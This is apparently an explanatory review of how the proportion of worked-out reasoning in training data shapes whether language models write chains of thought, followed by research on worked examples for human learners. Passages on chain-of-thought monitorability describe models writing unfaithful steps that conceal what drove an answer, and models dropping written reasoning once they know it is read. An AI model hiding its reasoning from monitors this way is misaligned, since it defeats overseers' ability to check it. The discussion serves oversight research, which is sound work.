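# How the share of worked-out reasoning in training data affects whether language models reason in writing

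## What it means for a model to reason in writing

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, only some of which shows the reasoning behind its conclusions. For example, a worked solution in a textbook sets out each step before the result, while the answer key at the back gives only the result. A model that has learned from both kinds of text can write intermediate steps before answering, or it can answer at once and do any necessary reasoning inside the network.

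Worked-out text is training text that shows the steps to an answer before giving it. Answer-only text answers a question that needs several steps without showing them. The share is the fraction of a training mixture that is worked-out text. Developers usually adjust the share to make models more accurate, but it may also affect whether models reason in writing and whether someone who reads that reasoning learns how the model reached its answer.

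### Tokens, training stages and chains of thought

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one of them, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, a program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token at each position and records a loss of −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. This procedure treats written reasoning like any other text, so the model learns to produce a line of arithmetic where similar text in the training data tends to contain one.

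Developers train language models in stages, and few publish the data they use in each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training, a later part of pretraining, used a smaller, selected mixture of 100 billion tokens. This mixture was rich in mathematics and code and included "thinking traces", which are long stretches of reasoning written by other models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the models on example prompts and the responses they should give, and the next stage used pairs of better and worse responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes those that score well, for instance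 by reaching a correct final answer, more likely.

Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct were trained from the same base model, but only Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Since models with the same pretraining can differ in this way, anyone describing the effect of the share of worked-out reasoning in training data has to specify the training stage.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the set of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a prompt can elicit one. When they put eight worked examples before a question, the largest models they tried solved more than twice as many problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, as when the models answered directly. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they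 answered directly. The prompt changed no parameters, so the large models must have learned to write useful steps in earlier training.

Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such steps by default. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a prompted chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other outputs, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers leaves the steps unsupervised, and the model comes to use them to work out the answer.

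### One problem, written four ways

Take a small problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 14 pens and sells 17 pens; how many are left? A training document might continue in any of these ways:

| Form | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 25. |
| Tidy worked solution | Three boxes of 14 pens make 42 pens. 42 − 17 = 25. The answer is 25. |
| Exploratory working | 3 × 14 is 32, and 32 − 17 = 15. Check the product: 3 × 10 = 30 and 3 × 4 = 12, which makes 42, not 32. So 42 − 17 = 25. The answer is 25. |
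| Answer first | The answer is 25. Three boxes of 14 pens make 42 pens, and 42 − 17 = 25. |

A model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. In the answer-only version, only the question comes before "25", so both the multiplication and the subtraction have to happen inside the network. In the tidy solution, 42 is already in the text, so only the subtraction remains. The same is true of the exploratory version, provided the model uses the corrected 42 rather than the earlier 32.

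The answer-first version contains every step of the tidy one, but the steps come after the answer, so the model again has only the question when it predicts "25". It can then fit the explanation to that answer, whether or not the answer is right. The answer-only and answer-first versions therefore train the model to predict the answer given the question alone, while the tidy and exploratory versions train it to predict the answer given the question and the steps.

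Wei and colleagues tested whether the order of the reasoning and the answer matters, though in prompts rather than training text. When their examples put the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well on GSM8K as with no reasoning. Replacing the steps with a row of dots didn't help either, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and not just their length.

Text that gives the answer before the explanation is not worked-out reasoning, although a count of documents that contain explanations would include it. Tidy working, which goes straight to the answer, and exploratory working, which includes mistakes and their corrections, both qualify. Only exploratory working shows a model how to continue after an error, but it also trains the model to predict the error.

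### Having to write, and tending to write

A model externalizes its reasoning when it reasons in written steps. It reasons internally when it does multi-step computation inside the network without writing the steps. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might externalize its reasoning. Necessity is the degree to which the model cannot solve a task without writing steps. Propensity is how often it writes steps when it is free not to.

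Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. The computation for a later token can use what lower layers produced for earlier tokens, but no result moves from a higher layer back down to a lower one. When the model writes a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack, and the computation can continue from there. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point.

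Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. They caution that only some of the reasoning has to appear in writing, and that other reasoning, including the part an overseer would most want to see, may stay inside the model. The level of difficulty at which a model needs written steps also changes, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without them.

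To measure necessity, an experimenter compares the model's accuracy when it must answer at once with its accuracy when it writes out steps first. To measure propensity, the experimenter lets the model respond freely and counts the responses that contain steps. A large model may well get the pen problem right without writing any steps and still write out the multiplication every time, which is high propensity with low necessity. Training for brevity could produce the reverse, a model that rarely writes steps and fails on the problems that need them.

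Whether a model reasons in writing from habit or from need matters for safety, because a habit is easier to lose. A model might stop writing out its reasoning under a penalty for length, or once it has information that someone reads its steps, if it doesn't need the writing to complete the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that in the published cases where a chain of thought exposed misbehaviour, it is unclear how much the model needed to write out its reasoning and how much it was merely inclined to.

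### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Written steps can be good or bad in three ways that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the steps. Faithfulness is how closely the written steps match the ones the answer depends on. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the steps what drove the model's behaviour.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade legibility from 0 to 4. Text can score 4 even if it is confused, explores wrong paths, or has no bearing on the final output. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to arrive at the same output. A chain of thought in a language the user cannot read may score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. They do not grade faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the network's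 internal computation, because nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough to check.

Monitorability involves a reader as well as a text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of what the model does, such as whether it is acting harmfully. The monitor may be a person or another model.

The pen problem shows how these can differ. Suppose the prompt also contains a teacher's note that wrongly gives the answer as 28, and the model answers 28 because of the note.

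- The model writes "3 × 15 = 45, and 45 − 17 = 28" and leaves the note out. The steps are perfectly legible. They are unfaithful, and a reader who wants to know whether the note had any influence learns nothing.
- The model writes, in French, that it is taking the teacher's figure. The steps are faithful. For a monitor with no French, which is Guan and colleagues' own example, they are neither legible nor monitorable.
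- The model mentions the teacher's figure and then writes a derivation of 28 that played no part in the answer. The derivation is unfaithful, yet a reader looking for the influence of the note would find it.

Guan and colleagues accept the last case as good enough for oversight, without requiring faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa.

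### Three ways to count a share

"Twenty per cent reasoning data" can mean several things. The simplest measure is the share of documents, but this can differ greatly from the share of tokens because worked-out documents tend to be long and answer-only ones short. In the published list of sources for Olmo 3's mid-training, the nine sources of thinking traces make up about 8.3% of the tokens but only about 1.4% of the documents. A single source of short multiple-choice questions, which a model generated from Reddit discussions, makes up 5.9% of the tokens and about 43% of the documents. The traces average about 2,500 tokens each, and the questions average fewer than 60.

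Neither figure for the traces is the exact share of worked-out text, because Ettinger and colleagues list several sets of synthetic mathematics under another heading, and some of those also contain solutions. A multiple-choice question that asks for one fact has no steps to leave out, so it isn't answer-only text.

The third count is by weight in the loss, meaning how much each kind of text contributes to the quantity that training minimizes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, describes two common ways to average the loss. The first takes the mean over all tokens in a batch, so long responses weigh more. The second takes the mean within each response and then across responses, so all responses weigh the same. In a batch with one worked-out solution of 800 tokens and four bare answers of 50 tokens each, worked-out text makes up 20% of the documents and 80%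 of the tokens. Its weight in the loss is 80% under the first method and 20% under the second.

The same choice arises within a single response. In a plain average over tokens, long reasoning counts for far more than a short answer. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a paper on training one model on another's outputs, therefore averages the two parts separately and weights them equally.

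Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use all three counts in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. In their mathematical analysis, the share is a loss weight, applied after averaging over the steps of each reasoning chain, so a chain of eight steps counts no more than a chain of two. They vary the fraction of documents in an experiment on chains of relationships between people, and the fraction of tokens in one on mathematical text. In the analysis and the relationship experiment, the alternative to a reasoning chain is a single one-step fact, not an answer with its steps removed.

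Repetition drives the counts further apart. Good worked-out text is scarce, so a training run may go through the same documents many times. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the number of passes as

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the share of tokens, D_total the number of tokens in the whole run and D_target the number of distinct tokens in the scarce dataset. The mathematical experiment of Huang and colleagues had 277 million tokens of reasoning data and a budget of 10 billion. A share of 10% therefore meant between three and four passes over the same solutions, 20% about seven, and 100% about 36. Between 10% and 50% the token share grows fivefold while the model sees not one new solution. If the rest of the mixture did not repeat, worked-out text went from about 3% of the distinct tokens to about 5%.

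Models also learn less from later passes. In the formula that Sedova and colleagues fitted to their training runs, the value of a repeated dataset levels off as r grows, and loss on the scarce kind of text eventually rises. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20 when the repeated text was mixed with plenty of fresh general text. So when a model does worse with a high share of reasoning text, the cause may be too much of that text or just too much repetition of it.

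The same problem arises whenever someone compares runs of different lengths, because a dataset that makes up a fixed percentage of the training data is repeated more times in a longer run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) used short runs, a sixteenth of the full length, to predict the best proportion of web text to mix with a small set of Wikipedia articles. For their largest model, the prediction was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank the datasets so that the short runs repeated them as many times as the full run did, the error fell to 0.10.

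Two training runs with the same length and the same share of reasoning data can also differ in how much of that data is repeated. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on a trillion tokens, of which 20%, or 200 billion, were reasoning data. One of their reasoning datasets had 336 billion tokens, enough to supply the 200 billion without repetition. Another had 1.2 million examples, which would have had to average more than 160,000 tokens each to do the same.

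### What an experiment would have to measure

Experiments can test whether the share of worked-out reasoning in training data changes how often a model writes steps, how much it can do without them, and whether the steps are faithful. To test the first, researchers need models that differ only in their training mixture, and prompts that leave the form of the answer open. To test the second, they must have the same models answer immediately. One test of faithfulness is to alter a written step and see whether the answer changes with it.

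Most experiments that vary the mixture of training data do not measure whether a model reasons in writing. Akter and colleagues report accuracy on mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. Huang and colleagues report final-answer accuracy in their controlled tasks and, for mathematical text, the loss on reference solutions. Accuracy can rise because a model writes better steps or because it needs them less, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

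## How written steps in the training text teach a model to write steps

During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model learns when to reason in writing the same way it learns spelling and facts, by minimising next-token loss. Answer-only text and worked-out text add different terms to that loss, and comparing them shows which behaviour each kind of text makes more likely.

### What each loss rewards

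For answer-only text, the loss is

−log p(answer | question)

where the vertical bar means "given". In worked-out text, the steps come between the question and the answer. The probability of the whole continuation is the probability of the steps times the probability of the answer once the steps are there. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, describe prompted reasoning with the same product. The logarithm turns it into a sum, so the loss is

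−log p(steps | question) − log p(answer | question, steps)

The loss on answer-only examples falls when the model gives the right answer a higher probability immediately after the question. The model can do this by computing the answer internally or by memorizing it. Either way, it also learns that an answer tends to directly follow such a question.

The first term of the worked-out loss falls when the model expects steps after the question and predicts their content, so this is the term that makes writing steps more likely. The second falls when the model uses the steps, such as the 42 in the pen problem. A model can do well on both terms and still be unable to answer straight after the question, because worked-out text never has the answer there.

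Neither loss depends on which form produces more correct answers. Suppose that a fraction f of the documents with a certain kind of question continue with steps, and that the model gives probability p to continuing that way. The average loss on this choice is

−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals f. If 20% of the documents show steps, the loss is 0.50 at p = 0.2, 0.64 at p = 0.05 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. Next-token training therefore pushes the model to write steps as often as they appear in its data, even on questions that it gets right only when it writes them.

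### Matching the rate in the data

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested how the share of worked-out examples in training data affects how often a model writes steps. They used a task called parity, in which the input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Long training examples give the running product after every number, while short ones give only the final product. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on rows of 50 numbers and varied the fraction of long examples. They sampled responses, which means picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The fraction of responses with steps was about the same as the fraction of long examples in the training data. Long responses were correct and short ones were no better than coin flips,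 so with 25% long examples the accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

The result changes under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The models then wrote steps either always or never, and the switch came when long examples made up about a third of the data. To see why, let p be the share of long examples. A long response starts by repeating the first number in the row. A short response consists of just the product, which the model has to guess, so half the time it equals that first number. Once the model has written that number, continuing has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so continuing is more probable only if p is above one third. When Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication, the switch came close to one half.

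So with a share of 25%, the same model writes steps in a quarter of its sampled responses and none of its greedy ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) reports a related finding for ordinary pretrained models. Without a special prompt, the models reasoned step by step in some continuations that began with a less probable first token, which greedy decoding would not have chosen.

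After reinforcement learning, how often a model writes steps depends less on their share of the training data, because the training favors whichever form gets the answer right more often. On the parity task, one method trains the model only on its correct responses. These include every long response, with steps, and half of the short ones, without steps, so the odds of writing steps double in each round. A model that starts out writing steps 5% of the time does so more than a third of the time after the fourth round. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on GSM8K problems, only 5% of which included steps. With reinforcement learning, its responses grew longer and it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. Its accuracy and response length then kept rising, and its reasoning stopped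 resembling the fine-tuning text. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining by then.

### One share, two contexts

In the parity experiment, the questions all looked alike. Real training text includes many kinds of document, and some show steps far more often than others. Suppose 10% of the documents in a corpus are exercises, and 90% of those show steps. The other 90% are quick questions, and 5% of those show steps.

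| | Exercises | Quick questions | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| … with steps | 90 (90%) | 45 (5%) | 135 (13.5%) |
| Exercises doubled | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| … with steps | 180 (90%) | 45 (5%) | 225 (20.5%) |

Doubling the number of exercises raises the share of all documents that contain written steps from 13.5% to about 20.5%. But a model that matches its training data and can tell exercises from quick questions will still write steps in 90% of its responses to exercises and 5% of its responses to quick questions.

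Doubling the exercises changes how often the model writes steps only when a prompt could be either an exercise or a quick question. If the prompt gives no hint, the model writes steps as often as the corpus does overall, and that share rises from 13.5% to 20.5%. A partial hint makes the change larger. For example, if a phrase is nine times as common in exercises as in quick questions, a prompt containing it is equally likely to be either in the original corpus, and the model writes steps 47.5% of the time. After the doubling, the prompt is twice as likely to be an exercise as a quick question, and the rate rises to about 62%.

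A developer could also reach 20.5% by keeping the number of exercises the same and adding steps to quick questions until about 13% of them had some. The model would then write steps for quick questions more than twice as often as it would after the doubling. The overall share is therefore not enough to predict how often a model writes steps, which also depends on which documents contain the steps and how closely a user's prompt resembles those documents.

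Worked examples in a prompt can be seen as one such strong hint. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B either short worked examples or long ones taken from a reasoning model. With the long examples, its average output on GSM8K rose from 92 tokens to 364 and its accuracy from 27% to 46%. When they used examples from an unrelated task, such as tracking coin flips, models still did arithmetic on the arithmetic problems. The examples set the form of the response, but its content still came largely from pretraining.

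### Where real models depart from their data

The calculation assumes that a model keeps its contexts separate. Hybrid reasoning models allow a direct test of this, because an instruction in the prompt tells them whether to "think" at length before answering. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples in three ways: with only long thinking responses, with only no-think responses, and with a mixture of five thinking responses to four no-think ones. When told not to think, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 64,622 times in total. The model trained only on no-think responses averaged 430 tokens and never used those words. Its responses were still long enough to contain some working, so the experiment compares long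 reasoning with short reasoning, not steps with bare answers.

The mixed model wrote more and was also more accurate, at 77% against 53%. On AIME24, a set of harder problems, the same model hardly leaked, with 854 tokens against 583 and a single "wait" or similar word. Habits therefore spread from one context to another, but how far depends on the question. In the imagined corpus, doubling the exercises might push the rate for quick questions above 5%.

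*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes the leak partly to the two modes sharing parameters. Giving each mode some parameters of its own made no-think responses shorter and reduced the leak. Training in one mode can also change how distinct the two modes are. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in no-think mode comes from behaviour that the model previously showed only in think mode.

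The calculation also assumes that the model has room to learn everything in its data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and tested how many facts they could recall. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies until they made up about 30% of the mixture, and then improved quickly. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20%, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A model of limited size lowers its loss most by using its capacity for common material, so it may learn nothing from a rare kind of text until that text's share passes a threshold.

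Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump when the rare material was worked examples of calculating a line's slope, though they checked only the final answers. If exercises in the imagined corpus were below such a threshold, doubling them could take a small model from not learning the method to learning it well. The form of a worked solution is probably much easier to learn than the method, and a model that had learned only the form would write fluent but wrong steps, as Wei and colleagues' small models did.

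### Why steps help

Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even a shallow transformer can represent parity for a row of any length. A transformer's fixed number of layers is one reason written steps can improve an answer, but it therefore doesn't explain the parity results. The models failed to learn parity from short examples because they would have needed too many to be practical. The long examples split the problem into multiplications simple enough to learn.

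Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer another explanation in *Why think step by step?*, based on which facts appear together in the training text. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but the article on France rarely mentions the climate of Paris. A model trained on this text learns both facts well but seldom sees France linked directly to the climate of its capital. When asked about that climate, the model can write "the capital of France is Paris" and then use what it learned about Paris.

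In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that, given A, B is true with probability 0.9, and that C has probability 0.8 when B is true and 0.1 when it is false. Then P(C | A) is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model can work this out from text about A and B and text about B and C, without ever having seen A and C together.

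Prystawski and colleagues prove that estimating through intermediate variables helps in a simplified case, where the variables form a chain and the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. Their loss has one term for fitting the data and another that favours treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, only the second term affects the direct estimate, so that estimate is uniform. The estimate through intermediate variables is also pushed toward uniform, but it keeps part of the true relationship and so has less bias.

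They then trained transformers on samples from random networks of 100 variables, each 0 or 1. Each sample listed a cluster of closely connected variables and ended with a target variable. For certain strongly related pairs of variables, the researchers removed one member from any sample that would have contained both. The model later estimated one member of such a pair from the other better when it could first generate values for other variables than when it had to answer at once. It chose those variables itself, and about 70% of the time they accounted for all the influence between the pair.

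The advantage largely disappeared when each sample listed nearly all the variables. It also depended on the variables within a cluster influencing each other, since otherwise the model had no reliable links to chain together. For pairs that appeared together in local clusters, direct answers were already close to perfect.

Prystawski and colleagues varied which variables appeared together, not the share of worked-out text. When the model chose its own variables, it could also go straight to the target, but the researchers mainly compared the accuracy of its estimates with and without other variables. Their experiment is therefore mainly about whether a model needs steps, not whether it tends to write them. It suggests that a model needs steps less for a question if its training text often puts the question's subject next to the answer. But with samples that listed every variable and left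 out no pairs, the model needed more than three times as much training to do as well by answering directly as it did with local samples and steps.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, give a related account in which the model combines many paths through its training text. They trained a small transformer on random walks through a graph of facts. One sentence might say that A is the son of B, and the next that B is the son of C. They then asked for relationships missing from the graph, such as whose grandchild A is. To predict the model's answers, they scored each candidate by a weighted sum,

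score = Σ (weight of rule × probability of reaching the candidate by that rule)

where a rule is a sequence of relationships, such as "son of" followed by "son of". On the two smallest graphs, the model's probabilities were closer to this weighted sum than to one that treated all rules equally. Its accuracy was about the same as the weighted sum's or better.

In this test, the model answered immediately, so it must have combined the links internally. The path account therefore covers both silent and written reasoning, and does not by itself predict which one a model will use. It suggests that worked-out text is useful for the links it contains, separately from teaching the habit of writing steps. In a second experiment, the same researchers cut up existing solutions to word problems, reconnected the steps in new orders and continued training a pretrained model on the result. This produced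 higher accuracy on three sets of problems than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Both accounts imply that a model can learn every link and still fail to answer directly. Similarly, *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that a model may learn each step in pretraining and still struggle with the whole problem, because its training text never showed how the steps fit together.

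### Scratchpads, working memory, prompts and code

Researchers trained models to write steps before they had these explanations. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results in a space they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, a model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, either all with a scratchpad or all without. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, and they had some success with nine- and ten-digit numbers. The models without one failed even at the largest size tested, a billion parameters.

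Writing out steps did not always help. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, a model that had to write out everything a program did before predicting its output got 5% right, while a model that predicted the output directly got 10%. The first model also had to learn to predict the steps, and it probably had too few examples to do that well.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) moved such examples into pretraining with Galactica, Meta AI's model for science. The training data included 21,543 problems with worked solutions placed between a pair of special tokens that marked a working memory. These problems made up about 9 million of 106 billion tokens, or less than 0.01%. When a prompt called for the working memory, the largest model's score on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions rose from 35.8% to 41.3%, but the two smallest models with published scores did slightly worse.

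This fits the calculation with two contexts. These examples made up a tiny share of the whole corpus but 100% of the text that followed the opening token. But Taylor and colleagues published no comparison with a model that had not seen the examples, and most of the corpus was scientific papers, which must also have contained a good deal of reasoning.

Taylor and colleagues also observed that much of the step-by-step reasoning on the internet is incomplete, because people write down the main steps and do the rest in their heads to avoid a long and tedious text. The worked-out loss contains a term for every written step given the steps before it, so where the writer skipped something, the model has to make a larger jump internally. Worked-out text with large gaps therefore trains a model partly in the same way as answer-only text.

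Chain-of-thought prompting, which followed in 2022, used neither the fine-tuning nor the special tokens. Its benefit disappeared when Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer, as we would expect from the two losses. In another control, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K but did help on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to derive from the question. Full chains of thought brought little or no gain on the simplest one-step problems.

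A prompt could bring out steps that no one had deliberately taught, so researchers looked for the source of those steps in pretraining. One candidate was code, which sets out a procedure one operation at a time. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 gigabytes of text with one also trained on about 50 gigabytes of Python. The second model scored higher on logic questions (40.9% against 36.4%) and analogies (36.1% against 32.2%), but hardly any higher on science questions. Adding code during fine-tuning instead had mixed effects on the same tests.

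These results are weak evidence that code teaches models to write steps. The second model had more data as well as different data, and it used a different token vocabulary. Ma and colleagues also scored these tests by checking which of the given answers the model rated most probable, so it never had to write any reasoning. Source code also usually lists operations without their results, like a worked solution that reads "multiply, then subtract" and leaves out the 42. Nye and colleagues noted that large models often couldn't predict the output of programs for tasks they could solve. They got better results by fine-tuning on traces, which record the value of every variable after each line runs. On simple synthetic programs, the model predicted the output correctly 41.5% of the time when it wrote a trace first, and 20% of the time when it answered directly.

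## What studies of human learners found about worked examples

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people learn from worked examples, which are problems printed with step-by-step solutions. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reproduces one that asks for the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white ball from a box of 3 red and 2 white balls, without putting the first ball back. The solution gives 3/5 for the first draw and 2/4 for the second, then multiplies them to get 3/10.

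### The algebra experiments

In 1985, Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on algebra. The first compared students in Year 9, students in Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at distinguishing similar-looking equations that need different solutions. This fitted the hypothesis that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas, remembered patterns for recognizing a type of problem and knowing which moves solve it.

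The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help students acquire schemas. According to Aditomo's (2009) critical review, *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning*, the participants were ninth-grade students learning to rearrange equations. One task was to solve a = ag + b for a. A worked solution would show a − ag = b, then a(1 − g) = b, then a = b/(1 − g). One group studied examples like this paired with practice problems, while the other only solved problems.

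Studying the worked examples took students considerably less time than solving the problems. Students who studied the examples also solved similar problems faster afterwards and made fewer mathematical errors. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, they took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*. They had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know the rules of algebra only through a few schemas, and may learn general rules only with a lot of practice on more varied problems.

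### Why studying can beat solving

Aditomo describes the earlier experiment that led to Sweller's explanation. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, they could go 31, 93, 24, 72, 3. Alternating the two moves solved every problem. Most students solved the problems easily, but very few noticed the pattern. Sweller and his co-workers argued that the students had focused on the gap between the current number and the goal, which left little attention for what the problems had in common.

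Cognitive load theory generalizes this explanation. It holds that working memory can keep only about five new items for a few seconds, and that people must process new information there before they can store it in long-term memory. Searching for a solution uses some of that capacity without teaching the learner anything. A worked example removes the need to search, so the learner can use that capacity to study the structure of the solution.

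Aditomo questioned how well the evidence supported the claim, made by the theory's strongest advocates, that teaching with little guidance generally leads to worse learning. Eleven studies of mathematics learning had mixed results. Two experiments with third- and fourth-grade children found no advantage for worked examples over ordinary problems. Most studies consisted of a single short session, usually followed immediately by a test in the same room and the same format.

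### The pooled effect in mathematics

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies, from elementary school to university. On average, students who studied worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (Hedges' g = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples did better than about 68% of the comparison group.

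Worked examples had a medium-sized effect whether students used them to learn something new or to practise it. Correct examples alone had a larger effect than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two. Asking students to explain the examples to themselves made the effect smaller.

Results varied widely around these averages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), a poster presenting an earlier version of the analysis, reported an average effect of 0.43. Its 185 results ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 were negative. The researchers estimated that differences between the studies accounted for about 94% of the variation, and chance for the rest. None of the factors they tested explained those differences to a statistically significant degree. The later finding about prompts therefore depends on which studies and factors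 the researchers included, and it deserves less confidence than the average effect.

### Learners who explain the steps to themselves

Worked examples often leave out the reasons for their steps. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues cite a physics textbook example in which a block hangs from three strings. The solution treats the knot where the strings meet as "the body", but gives no reason for choosing the knot over the block. The student has to work out that the forces on the knot add up to zero.

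Chi and colleagues asked eight students to talk aloud as they studied three such examples, and invited them to explain each line to themselves. The students then solved 19 problems. The four who solved the most averaged 82%, and the four who solved the fewest averaged 46%. While studying, the more successful students had made about 15.9 comments explaining the physics per example, compared with 4.3 for the others. About a third of the successful students' explanations drew on Newton's laws, while almost none of the others' did. The two groups had stated Newton's laws equally completely before they saw the examples.

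The number of explanations correlated strongly with later success on problems like the examples (r = 0.76). But the study had only eight students, and the researchers did not assign any of them to explain more or less. The successful students also spent almost twice as long on each example, 13 minutes compared with 7.4 for the others. Explaining may have helped students learn, or students who understood more may have had more to explain.

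Experiments that prompt students to explain can separate these possibilities. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, reports a meta-analysis in which such prompts had an average effect of 0.79 when students were studying text, 0.48 when they were solving problems and 0.36 when they were studying worked examples. Two of the studies in Aditomo's review found no benefit from prompts with worked examples, and a third found that the prompts made results worse. Prompting learners to explain therefore helps on average, but with worked examples the benefit is smaller and less reliable than the correlation in Chi and colleagues' study might suggest.

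### Taking the steps away

A teacher can also remove the steps gradually, a method known as fading. With the problem about the balls, a student would first study the complete solution. In the next problem of the same kind, the student would do only the final multiplication. In a third, the student would also work out the second draw, and in a fourth, the student would solve the whole problem.

Critics had suggested that worked examples look good only because researchers compare them with unaided problem solving. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that supports students while they solve problems. One version included faded examples. In the first experiment, students given the faded examples acquired about as much procedural skill as the others in less time.

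Fading makes sense because learners need examples less as they gain experience. In an experiment with apprentices in mechanical trades, Kalyuga and colleagues found that beginners did better after studying worked examples than after solving problems, and reported less mental effort. Once the apprentices had more experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better. Researchers call this expertise reversal. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies that found the same pattern for instructional support in general. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428.

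The timing of the test also matters. In *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term problem-solving performance*, a 2025 experiment, people who had already learned the basics either studied more examples or solved practice problems. The two groups' results did not differ significantly five minutes later, but after a week those who had solved problems did better. Most of the studies Aditomo reviewed tested learners immediately, so they could have missed a difference like this.

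### Whether thinking aloud changes thinking

Chi and colleagues based their results on what students said while studying. They state the usual assumption behind this method, that people who talk while solving a problem are voicing the contents of their working memory.

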